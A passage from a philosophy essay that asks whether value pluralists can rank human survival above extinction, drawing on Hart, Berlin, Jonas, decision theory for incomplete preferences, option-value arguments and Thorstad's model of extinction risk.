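| Food, clothes and shelter are scarce | Some form of property, and a way to make binding promises |
| Their foresight and self-control are limited | Organised punishment for those who cheat |

Hart calls these rules the minimum content of natural law. They are necessary only while the facts stay as they are. If people grew shells that nobody could pierce, they would lose one obvious reason to forbid killing, and if they could extract food from the air, they might not need property. The rules also depend on the wish to survive, and Hart doesn't argue that people ought to have that wish. He says anyone who asks how people should live together has to assume that they generally want to live.

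Hart also thinks we couldn't keep concepts such as "danger", "harm", "need" and "cure" if we took away the general wish to live, because these words describe things partly by how they affect survival. That is a good reason to think the wish is deep-seated, but one person who lacks it can still use the concepts that other people's wish to live sustains. A member of the sect that longs for extinction, for example, knows that a plague is dangerous and may welcome it for that reason.

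### Berlin's moral minimum

Berlin held a similar view, though he may not have got it from Hart's book. *European Unity and its Vicissitudes*, a lecture he gave in Vienna on 21 November 1959, opens with how human beings slaughtered one another in the twentieth century, which he thought no earlier century had matched. He then said that revulsion at such crimes had revived the idea of natural law, which some people now based on empirical rather than religious grounds. Hart's book came out two years later, but he had published a sketch of his argument in 1958. Berlin later endorsed Hart's version in several letters.

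Berlin's moral minimum consists of the basic rules and protections that he thought nearly all human societies share. He says people have accepted these rules so widely and for so long that keeping them has become part of what we mean by a normal human being. A normal person couldn't easily break them "without a qualm of revulsion". Berlin also wrote that the purpose of normal human societies is "in the first place to survive", and only then to satisfy people's deepest interests.

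The political theorist Jonathan Riley builds a two-level interpretation of Berlin on remarks like these. Survival and a small set of basic rights take priority over any value that conflicts with them, and above that level Berlin's many values compete with no fixed order. *From Pluralism to Liberalism* (2010), an article that disputes this reading, lists the rights Riley has in mind, including subsistence, safety from attack, freedom from slavery and arbitrary arrest, and freedom to emigrate. Riley uses them to separate minimally liberal cultures from barbaric ones. Another theorist, William Galston, similarly describes Berlin's moral world as divided by a horizontal line, with universal values below it and pluralism above it, and adds that the real argument is about where to draw the line.

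Berlin didn't always treat survival as the only basic priority. He also wrote that "the first public obligation is to avoid extremes of suffering", which could favour extinction if the future held enough extreme suffering. And he was unwilling to say what justified the basic rights. When an interviewer asked how he decided on their basis, he replied, "How do you decide anything?" *From Pluralism to Liberalism* interprets him as believing that people could judge well without an absolute principle, and interprets his defence of liberalism as a judgement of that kind.

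Riley's lower level also includes both survival and basic rights for everyone, but a society can survive without granting those rights to all its members. Hart points out that a society has to protect some of its members to last, but not all of them. He recalls a scene in *Huckleberry Finn* in which Aunt Sally hears that a steamboat explosion has killed a black man and is relieved that nobody got hurt. Slave-owning societies lasted for centuries with that attitude. Berlin similarly said that people were deceiving themselves if they thought the Soviet system was too oppressive to last. So the need to survive can't be the whole reason for giving everyone basic rights. If only a brutal world government could prevent extinction, survival and those rights would conflict, and we couldn't choose between them just by placing both on the lower level.

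### The priority problem

Critics of liberal pluralism ask what entitles a pluralist to put any value first, which Bourke (2011), in *The Politics of Incommensurability*, calls the "priority problem". The criticism is usually about liberty. Liberal pluralists say that the basic values are incommensurable and that no master value ranks them, but also that governments should put liberty ahead of values such as piety or tradition. John Gray argued that pluralism does not support this ranking and that it undermines the claim that liberalism is best for everyone. Boutland (2017), in *Liberalism and Pluralism*, thinks the political theorist Matthew Moore has stated the problem most precisely, as a charge of contradiction. The same charge applies to anyone who says both that values are incommensurable and that survival outweighs the rest.

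Moore goes further than Gray, concluding that pluralism amounts to relativism and leaves no way to rank values. That doesn't follow if incommensurable values can still be compared, as most of Berlin's defenders believe. Gray allows that a community can rank values within its own way of life. The pluralist could point out that nearly every community ranks survival highly, but this is nearly always the community's own survival, and some religious communities have looked forward to the end of the world.

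Showing that values can be compared answers the charge of contradiction, but it doesn't establish which value takes priority. Riley says that survival's priority comes from common decency. Berlin's idea of decency includes both pluralism and the basic rules, so a person can accept both without deriving either from the other. This seems logically right, since someone can believe that there are many great composers and that Bach is the greatest, although the first belief is no evidence for the second.

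Berlin bases the authority of decency on what most people, in most places and at most times, have accepted. If the sect's members reject survival, he can call them abnormal, and by his definition they may be. But that would only mean that they don't share the common view, which they already know. To show that they are mistaken, the pluralist would have to explain why what most people want is good.

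### Can pluralism supply its own ranking?

Some liberals think pluralism itself limits what governments may impose. Galston argues that if there is no single correct ranking of values, governments shouldn't impose policies they can justify only by claiming that there is one. He thinks people should be free to live by their own ranking, and to leave any group whose ranking they no longer share. *From Pluralism to Liberalism* objects that pluralism can show that a justification based on a single correct ranking fails without showing that the policy is wrong, since someone may defend the same policy in another way.

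The objection matters for extinction too. A pluralist could reject an argument for ending humanity as monist if it counted only suffering. She couldn't reject May's argument in the same way, because he counts the loss of art and science as real and still thinks the harm to animals may be worse.

George Crowder, another liberal pluralist, begins by criticizing Berlin for sometimes suggesting that people should value the freedom to choose because they must choose between conflicting values. Crowder replies that having to do something doesn't make it valuable. People also have to sleep, for example, but few rank sleep among the highest goods. His criticism applies equally to the claim that survival must be especially valuable because nobody can pursue any other value without it.

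Crowder argues that if there are many genuine values, a society where people can pursue many of them is better, other things being equal, than one where they can pursue few. He thinks liberal societies do best by this standard. His critics, including Robert Talisse, reply that incommensurable values can't support any particular set of values. It seems they could dispute the value of diversity too.

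The argument from diversity supports survival more strongly than it supports liberalism. To decide whether a liberal city realises more values than a traditional village, someone has to count them, and the villagers may count differently. An empty world is an easier case because it contains no friendship, justice or knowledge. A pluralist who thinks it better to realise more kinds of value therefore has a reason to prefer survival to an empty world. But human life also contains more kinds of evil, such as slavery and blackmail, and the argument does not establish how much diversity is worth when the alternative is less suffering. It supports the claim that survival is better in one respect, but not that survival outweighs everything else.

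Boutland tries to avoid the contradiction by distinguishing personal values, which shape individual lives, from political values, which shape societies. He thinks the two kinds aren't incommensurable with each other, so a pluralist can favour some political values without ranking one personal value above another. The continuation of humanity might belong to a third kind, which applies to the species. But sorting values into kinds wouldn't settle conflicts between them, such as the one that would arise if humanity could continue only through forced pregnancy.

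Bourke prefers not to rank values in advance. He defends basic rights and democratic deliberation with second-order reasons, such as the limits on what people can know and the need for fair procedures. People could deliberate about extinction in this way and might well decide against it. They would still need reasons to offer one another, and somebody would probably argue early on that everything else depends on survival.

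### What follows from dependence

Set out in steps, the argument from dependence looks like this:

1. Friendship, knowledge, justice and every other human value can exist only if human beings exist.
2. So survival is a condition of every other human value.
3. A condition of a value takes priority over that value.
4. So survival takes priority over every other human value.

The third step is false. You can't hear a concert without getting into the hall, but that doesn't make getting in more important than the music. If the orchestra never played, someone who got in would still miss what they came for. The third step would also rank the atmosphere above humanity, because people can't survive without it, and the Earth's gravity above the atmosphere, because gravity holds the air in place. If people want survival only for what it makes possible, its worth depends on what it actually makes possible.

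A defender could drop the general principle and say only that giving up survival for another human value is self-defeating. Someone who sacrifices humanity for liberty loses the liberty too. This is often a good reply, but it depends on how much of the other value would remain if humanity survived. Suppose people must choose between a century of freedom followed by a painless end and ten thousand years of total tyranny. Only the first option contains any freedom, so choosing it for the sake of freedom would not be self-defeating.

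The risks people face are usually less stark, and a hypothetical example can show what the dependence of other values on survival proves in such cases. Suppose humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving this century, and permanent mass surveillance would raise that chance to 95 per cent. The table lists four things that later centuries might contain. Each is measured on its own scale, where 100 is the amount if humanity survives without surveillance and 0 is the amount if humanity dies out.

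| | Effect of surveillance if humanity survives | Expected amount without surveillance | Expected amount with surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty | Falls by a quarter | 90 | 71.25 |
| Friendship | Falls by 3 per cent | 90 | 92.15 |
| Knowledge | No change | 90 | 95 |
| Human agony | No change | 90 | 95 |

Surveillance increases the expected amount of friendship, although it does friendship some harm, because there is a better chance that people will be around to have friends. It reduces the expected amount of liberty, even though liberty depends on survival just as much. If surveillance takes away a fraction *k* of some good, the expected amount of that good rises only when

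95(1 − *k*) > 90

which means that *k* must be less than 1/19, or about 5.3 per cent.

This helps a pluralist because she doesn't have to compare one row with another. If a way of reducing the risk diminishes every human good by less than a nineteenth, she can expect more of each of them, whatever their relative importance. (A strict pluralist may again object to treating liberty as an amount.) If the losses are larger, the argument from dependence no longer settles the question, and she has to weigh the goods she can expect more of against those she can expect less of.

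The last row is harder to deal with because survival is a condition of every human evil as well as every human good. Nobody can be tortured in a world without people, for example. If being a condition of all human goods gave survival priority, then being a condition of all human evils would seem to give priority to preventing survival, and the two can't both have priority. In the example, surveillance would have to reduce agony by more than a nineteenth before the expected amount of agony stopped rising.

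A defender might answer that people can get rid of evils and keep the goods, whereas extinction removes both. The strength of this reason for hope depends on what people are likely to do. Someone who thinks cruelty will decline can give it a lot of weight, but May would give it less because he expected the harm to animals to grow.

Showing that other values depend on survival also can't persuade someone who rejects survival as an aim. Hart didn't refute the suicide club, because he was writing about people who want to live. The sect's members need to survive long enough to write their pamphlets and win converts, so even they have to treat survival as a condition of what they value, but only until they have finished. They can accept the first two steps of the argument and still say they would be content for human values to end along with human beings.

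### From living people to the species

Hart uses "survival" to mean that living people go on living together. A hundred people aged sixty on an island, with no children and no way to have any, would need every rule in Hart's table, because they could injure one another and would have to share a limited supply of food. They could keep those rules until the last of them died, because the rules forbid killing but don't require anyone to have children.

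Berlin's remark that societies aim first to survive seems more relevant to human survival, because a society usually outlasts its members. But a society's survival can also conflict with humanity's. A government that threatens nuclear war may make its own country safer while putting everyone on Earth at greater risk. Riley separates human survival from individual self-preservation, since people in a war of all against all may fight hard to stay alive while destroying the rules that let them live together. But he still means the survival of people in society. If everyone freely stopped having children, they would break none of the basic rules about violence, property or promises, so common decency as Riley describes it would give little reason to object.

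We could bridge the gap by rebuilding Hart's argument around a different aim. Suppose most people want humanity to continue after their deaths, as Scheffler's doomsday case suggests. We can then add three more truisms: everyone dies, children need years of care, and some weapons and diseases could kill everybody. To achieve the aim, enough people must have and raise children, each generation must leave the planet fit to live on, and somebody must control those weapons and diseases.

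These requirements would be as conditional as Hart's, and people would have less reason to keep them. Hart's rules work partly because people are roughly equal, but people born in three hundred years can no more retaliate against us than Hume's weak creatures could. The selfish motive that helps to stop neighbours from attacking each other is therefore mostly missing between distant generations, and the rebuilt argument has to rely on people caring about what comes after them. Many do, but usually less than they care about staying alive themselves.

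The other way to bridge the gap is to show that the species ought to continue whether or not people want it to. The reason might be that future lives would be good or, as Frick thinks, that humanity has final value. Either way, survival would matter because of something good about human life. The pluralist could weigh that good against others, and the claim that every value depends on survival would add little.

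### Jonas's unconditional duty

Hans Jonas wanted a duty to preserve humanity that didn't depend on anyone's wishes or on how competing values were weighed. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argues that modern technology has given people the power to end human life on Earth or permanently damage it, and that older ethics, which dealt mostly with neighbours and contemporaries, had no rule for this. Under his new rule, people must act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life. A person may risk her own life for something she believes in, but Jonas thinks humanity as a whole has no right to suicide.

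His argument brings back something like the view of nature that Hart discarded. Jonas thinks living things really have purposes, and that a world with purposes is better than one without. Human beings are the creatures who can recognise this and take responsibility for it. His main example is a newborn baby. He thinks anyone who looks at one can see that they ought to look after it, without first asking whether they want to or what they would get in return. Because responsibility can exist only if there are beings capable of it, he concludes that the first duty is to make sure such beings go on existing.

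Caring for a baby is a good example of a duty that doesn't rest on a bargain, but it is owed to somebody who already exists. It doesn't follow that people must have babies so that there will be someone to look after. Jonas's step from the existence of responsibility to a duty to preserve beings who can bear it is open to a similar doubt. Doctors ought to treat the sick, but that doesn't mean we should preserve illness so that doctors can go on doing their duty. Jonas can answer that responsibility, unlike medicine, is good in itself. That may be true, but it is a claim about value, and a pluralist will ask why this value should always take priority over others. The claim also gives humans no special place if aliens or other successors could be responsible too.

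Jonas's rule can also conflict with itself. It protects genuine human life, but he was willing to consider autocratic government to avert disaster. If the autocrats kept power permanently and made responsible choice impossible for everyone else, people would survive without much of what Jonas wanted them to survive for. When either humanity's existence or its essence must be put at risk, a rule that forbids risking either leaves no permitted option, but a pluralist can treat both losses as serious and compare them.

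In a later essay, Jonas admitted that his argument could only give thoughtful people rational grounds for an option, and he said he had nothing better to offer. The sect's members could consider that option carefully and still reject it.

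## How to choose when the ranking is incomplete

Suppose a pluralist weighs everything she can think of and concludes that human survival and extinction are unranked. She still has to choose, because humanity will either continue or end while she thinks about it. She needs a rule for such cases.

### What the usual rule permits

The economist Amartya Sen distinguished optimising, which means choosing an option that is at least as good as every alternative, from maximising, which means choosing one that is not worse than any alternative. If survival and extinction are unranked, nobody can optimise, because neither is at least as good as the other. But choosing either one counts as maximising, because neither is worse. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, find it very plausible that rationality requires people to maximise when they know the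 outcome of each option.

In their example, you can save your mother from a flood or your father from an avalanche, but not both. Saving your father has a slight advantage, because you would then get the free grief counselling offered only to relatives of flood victims. Like the whipped cream on the apple pie, this doesn't settle the choice. You may save either parent, but you may not let both die, because that would be worse.

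The rule permits humanity to go extinct, though not in every way, since dying out in agony is worse than dying out peacefully. It also compares only outcomes, so living people may still have claims against anyone who wants to kill them. But if everyone stopped having children, the rule would give nobody a reason to object. It therefore permits humanity to continue but doesn't establish that humanity should, which is what the pluralist wanted to show.

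All this assumes that the two outcomes really are unranked, and that she hasn't just failed to see that survival is better.

### Choosing by will or commitment

Chang reports that many philosophers believe nobody can rationally justify choosing one of two incomparable options over the other. If so, someone torn between law and medicine could only pick one arbitrarily. Joseph Raz disagrees, and leaves the choice among eligible options to the will. In his essay "Incommensurability and Agency", he rejects the view that reasons require us to do whatever they favour most, a view that makes a choice look irrational when no reason settles it. A woman who goes to a concert instead of finishing her novel can explain what is good about the concert without also having to explain why it was better than the novel.

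On Raz's account, people who chose to continue could give all the reasons for survival described in earlier sections. People who chose extinction could also give reasons, and neither group could show that the other had chosen badly.

Ruth Chang thinks the will can do more than pick arbitrarily. In her later work on commitment, she distinguishes the reasons we find in the world from those we create by committing ourselves to something. When the reasons we find leave two options on a par, we can commit to one and so give ourselves a further reason to choose it. Suppose a man could happily settle in either of two towns and commits himself to one. That town's problems become his own in a way the other's do not. Chang contrasts him with someone who drifts into living there because moving there was cheaper.

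Many people, especially those with children, seem to have committed themselves to humanity's future in roughly this way. If Chang is right, they have reasons to protect it that an uncommitted observer lacks. But the sect that longs for extinction could commit itself to extinction, and its members would then have new reasons to pursue it. A commitment also gives reasons mainly to the person who makes it, which is a serious limitation when the choice affects everyone.

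### Two boxes and a dollar

In practice, people choose between risks of extinction, and incomplete rankings make choices under risk puzzling even in simple cases. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, considers someone who has no preference between two items, A and B, even if one of them comes with an extra dollar. A coin toss determines which item goes in the left box and which in the right, and a dollar is added to the right box. The person can't see inside the boxes and may take only one.

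| | A is in the right box | B is in the right box |
|---|---|---|
| Take the right box | A and a dollar | B and a dollar |
| Take the left box | B | A |

It seems obvious that you should take the right box, since both boxes give you an even chance of A or B and only the right one adds a dollar. But if you could look inside, you would be choosing either between A with a dollar and B, or between B with a dollar and A, and in both cases you would have no preference. If you know that already, why must you take the right box?

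Hare leans towards a theory he calls prospectism. It permits an option only if some consistent way of filling the gaps in your preferences gives that option the highest expected value. Each way of filling the gaps corresponds to a set of weights in the unanimity rule. However you fill them, the extra dollar gives the right box the higher expected value, so you must take it. Bales and colleagues reject this. They think you may choose an option if its outcome is no worse than the alternative's, whichever way the coin landed. That principle lets you take either box.

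An invented case shows why the disagreement matters. In thirty years a comet will arrive from the north or the south, with equal probability, and it will end humanity unless the only interceptor is on the correct side. Building the interceptor at the southern site would also give a poor town clean water for those thirty years.

| | Comet comes from the north | Comet comes from the south |
|---|---|---|
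| Build in the north | Survival | Extinction |
| Build in the south | Extinction, and clean water until then | Survival, and clean water |

Suppose survival and extinction are unranked, and supplying the town with clean water doesn't change that. Bales and colleagues' principle then lets the builders choose the northern site, even though this leaves the town without clean water and doesn't improve humanity's chances of survival. Hare's theory requires them to build in the south.

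Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, agree with Hare that you must take the extra good. They think we should consider the features of outcomes that we care about, not only whether one outcome is better overall. In the comet case, the considerations in favor of survival support both sites equally, as do those in favor of extinction. The only other consideration is the water, which favors the south.

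Bales and colleagues warn against counting features separately like this. In their example, a charity offers someone who has lost all his clothes one of two boxes. Each box has the same chance of containing a voucher for a suit shop, a voucher for a casual clothes shop, or a suit, and one box also contains a dollar. But only the box without the dollar could contain both the suit and the casual voucher, which would let him dress for work and for the beach. He should take that box, although the other looks better when each chance is counted separately. The warning is sound for goods that are worth more together, but it doesn't affect the comet case much, because clean water is worth about the same to the town wherever the comet comes from.

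Francis and Gustafsson also answer the argument about looking inside the boxes: what you would prefer with full information is not always a guide to what you should prefer without it. Suppose one ticket wins a prize if a coin lands heads, and another wins the same prize if it lands tails. You know you will prefer one of them once the coin has landed, but it would be silly to prefer either now.

So the builders should choose the southern site, even if survival and extinction are unranked. But this helps a defender of survival less than she might hope, because the two sites offered the same chance of survival. Suppose one policy gives humanity a 60 per cent chance of surviving and another gives it 50 per cent. Some ways of filling the gaps in the ranking place survival above extinction and favour the safer policy, while others place extinction higher and favour the riskier one. Hare's theory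 permits both policies, so reducing the risk of extinction would be optional unless it brought other large benefits. Bales and colleagues count a similar sensitivity to exact chances against Hare's theory, but it seems reasonable here because the two policies differ in something people may care about a great deal.

### How permitted steps can lead to a loss

Incomplete rankings also cause trouble when people make several choices in a row. Bales and colleagues imagine someone who swaps A for B, which is no worse, and then pays ten cents to exchange B for a better version, B+. Finally he swaps B+ for A, which is again no worse. He now has what he started with, minus ten cents, and a trader could repeat these swaps with him until he had no money left.

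Extinction can't be one step in a cycle of choices, because nobody comes back from it, but a society can plan to go extinct and then change its mind. Suppose the people of a thriving society decide to be the last generation. They stop having children, close the schools and let the teachers retire. Twenty years later they change their minds and start having children, with nobody trained to teach them. If extinction is unranked with both the thriving future and this damaged one, the rule permitted both decisions. Yet together the decisions leave the society with a damaged future when it could have had a thriving one, which was better under every reasonable weighting.

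Some philosophers would solve the problem by having people take their past choices into account. A society could refuse to choose anything worse than an option it had already turned down. Alarmingly, a society that had turned down the thriving future would then have to go through with extinction, because the damaged future is worse than the one it rejected. Extinction was only permitted at first, but twenty years later it would be compulsory, perhaps for people who had opposed it all along.

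A better solution is for the society to decide at the start not to stop and then turn back, because that is worse than carrying on throughout. It may still choose to carry on or to stop for good. The danger of changing course is therefore a reason to commit to one option, but it doesn't by itself favour survival.

### The choice that nobody can reverse

One argument for survival is that it has a lot of option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open. If people continue, they can usually stop later, but if they go extinct, they can't start again. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, part of a master's thesis, links this argument to Nick Bostrom and William MacAskill.

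An invented example shows how this could matter. Suppose continuing will prove to be worth either +4 or −6, with equal chances, and extinction is worth 0. If people can never stop once they have decided to continue, the expected value of continuing is

½ × 4 + ½ × (−6) = −1

so extinction looks better. Now suppose people would soon learn which future they were in, and would certainly stop on hearing bad news. The −6 becomes a 0, and continuing is worth

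½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2

If they would stop with a chance of only *q*, continuing is worth

½ × 4 + ½ × (1 − *q*) × (−6) = 3*q* − 1

which is positive only when *q* is more than one third.

| Chance *q* that people stop after bad news | Value of continuing |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1 |
| 0.2 | −0.4 |
| 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 1 | +2 |

The formula assumes that people stop a bad future before it does any harm. But continuing has irreversible effects too, because nobody can undo past suffering. If a bad future does 2 points of harm before people stop it, continuing is worth only 2*q* − 1, which is positive only if *q* is more than one half.

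### Would they stop?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, accept that leaving the decision to later generations has some option value, but they think it is small, because a very bad future would probably be run by indifferent or malicious people, who would make the decision worse than we could. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* likewise argues that people who have let the future become terrible are unlikely to be wise and kind enough to end it.

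This is a bigger problem than a low value of *q*. Suppose half of the bad futures result from honest mistakes and the other half are tyrannies, which are much worse.

| Future | Chance | Worth if nobody stops it | Chance that people stop it | Contribution to expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/2 | +4 | 0 | +2 |
| Honest mistake | 1/4 | −2 | 0.9 | −0.05 |
| Tyranny | 1/4 | −10 | 0.05 | −2.375 |

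The bad futures are still worth −6 on average, and people would stop them with an average chance of 0.475. Continuing is worth −0.425, the sum of the last column. Putting the average chance into the formula gives +0.425, which is too high because people mostly stop the less bad futures and leave the worst ones running. Continuing would be better than extinction only if the chance of tyrants stopping were more than 22 per cent.

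*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a Forethought essay, suggests that a dictator who suspected that moral arguments would change his mind could also arrange never to hear them. Even well-meaning people might find it hard to let humanity die out, since a few thousand dissenters could keep it going by having children.

*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* recommends putting some effort into improving the futures in which humanity survives, but doesn't conclude that anyone should make extinction more likely. One way to improve those futures is to make it easier for later people to change course. *Beyond Existential Risk* proposes, for example, that major treaties should lapse unless governments renew them, and that no single country or company should dominate the institutions that govern powerful AI. A pluralist who relies on option value has a special reason to support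 such measures, and a reason to distrust any plan that would save humanity by making its rulers impossible to remove.

### Whether there is anything to learn

The worked example assumed that people would find out whether their future was worth +4 or −6. But when two outcomes are unranked because of the values themselves, there may be nothing like this to find out. Someone could know every detail of a human future and of a planet full of wildlife and still find neither better, so waiting to learn more would not help her choose.

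But learning more facts can sometimes settle a comparison that the ranking leaves open. In the earlier example with three values, a better score for wild nature was enough to put survival ahead. Survival might also rank higher if people learn that they will restore the forests, and extinction might rank higher if they learn that misery will be widespread.

This allows a version of the option value argument that needs no common scale. Suppose people would reliably stop, before any harm was done, if they learned that extinction was better. Continuing would then be no worse than extinction now, whatever they learned. It would be better if they learned that survival was better, unranked if what they learned didn't settle the comparison, and the same if they learned that extinction was better and stopped. Bales and colleagues suggest a stronger principle for such cases, which requires people to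 choose one option over another if it is no worse in any possible situation and better in at least one. That would make continuing compulsory rather than optional.

Francis and Gustafsson reject a similar principle about preferences because it can lead someone to prefer gamble A to B, B to C, and C to A. Continuing and stopping are only two options, so they can't form such a circle, and the objection may not apply here. The weak point is again the assumption that people would reliably stop. The argument also gives her no reason to continue if she is sure that no future discovery could make survival better.

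### Choosing for everyone

Someone who resolves a hard choice by becoming a poet decides only for themselves, but anyone who ended humanity would decide for everyone. Suppose half of all people give most weight to human achievement, the other half give most weight to wild nature, and neither half is making a mistake. If those who favor nature caused human extinction, they would impose their weighting on people who could reasonably reject it, and they couldn't show that it was the right one.

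Continuing imposes something too. The chickens in factory farms never agreed to it, and neither did the future people who will turn out to be miserable. But someone who favours extinction can still live by her own values in a world that continues. She can have no children, spend her life protecting forests, and try to persuade other people. After extinction nobody can live by any values at all. (This difference is no comfort to the chickens, who can't take advantage of it.)

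The objection to imposing a contested choice is strongest when a few people could end humanity against everyone else's wishes, for example by releasing a pathogen. It is much weaker if everyone freely stops having children, because then no living person has forced the choice on another. The objection is also only to what people do, so a pluralist could accept it and still think that survival and extinction are unranked as outcomes.

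She could then use it to support a presumption in favour of survival. This presumption has to work as a default, so that people continue when weighing the reasons doesn't settle the choice. It can't work as one more small reason, because adding a small reason to one side doesn't rank two unranked options, just as free counselling doesn't decide which parent to save. Survival is a better default than extinction because it leaves more people free to disagree and reconsider.

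A default of this kind doesn't give humanity an absolute right to continue. If it became clear that the future held hopeless misery, and that extinction was better under every reasonable weighting, people would no longer need a default. The default also doesn't justify forcing anyone to have children, because that would impose a contested choice in an especially brutal way.

### How much survival may cost

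Nick Bostrom has suggested a rule of thumb, called Maxipok, that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, which means extinction or a drastic and permanent loss of humanity's potential. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against this rule. In one example, a strong world government would eliminate a 1 per cent risk that terrorists kill everyone with bioweapons, but its authoritarian control would make the whole future 5 per cent less valuable. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, its expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it, yet Maxipok favours accepting the government.

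The philosopher David Thorstad asks how much reducing the risk is worth in the first place. In *High risk, low reward*, he presents a simple model that he credits to Toby Ord. Every century of human life has the same value, *v*. Every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and nothing of value happens after extinction. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

The future is worth only four centuries if the risk is 20 per cent per century, but 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

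Now suppose we can remove a fraction *f* of this century's risk, without affecting the risk in later centuries. Our chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. If we do survive, what we gain is worth *v*/*r* on average, because a higher risk means that humanity can expect fewer centuries. Multiplying the two gives

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The initial level of risk cancels out, so the value of reducing this century's risk depends on the fraction removed. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life, whether it falls from 20 per cent to 10 per cent or from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century. Thorstad points out that removing a trillionth of the risk may be worth less than lifting several people out of poverty.

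A pluralist can't measure *v* with one number, but she can apply the model to each value separately. Removing a tenth of the risk adds a tenth of a century's friendship and knowledge, but also a tenth of a century's cruelty. She can't use the model to decide whether a century of human life is better than nothing. If she thinks it is unranked against an empty world, a tenth of a century is presumably unranked too.

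Thorstad also considers models in which later centuries are more valuable. If the value of a century grows steadily, so that the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first, then removing a tenth of a 20 per cent risk is worth half a century instead of a tenth of one. The assumption of constant risk is very important, because he finds a much bigger effect if humanity is living through a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall to a very low level. If the risk is 20 per cent per century for five centuries and 0.1 per cent after that, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about eight centuries. Thorstad doubts this hypothesis and thinks it lacks good support.

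The hypothesis greatly affects how much people should sacrifice temporarily, but not how much they should give up permanently. If the risk stays at 20 per cent, they should give up no more than a tenth of a century's goods to remove a tenth of this century's risk. If the risk will fall to 0.1 per cent after five centuries, almost any sacrifice that ends with this century would be worth making, judged by the totals alone. Removing a tenth of a 20 per cent risk raises the chance of surviving this century from 80 to 82 per cent, and the calculation used for mass surveillance then allows a permanent loss of at most 2.4 per cent of each good. That limit is the same however long and safe the later centuries are, because a permanent loss reduces the goods of those centuries by the same proportion.
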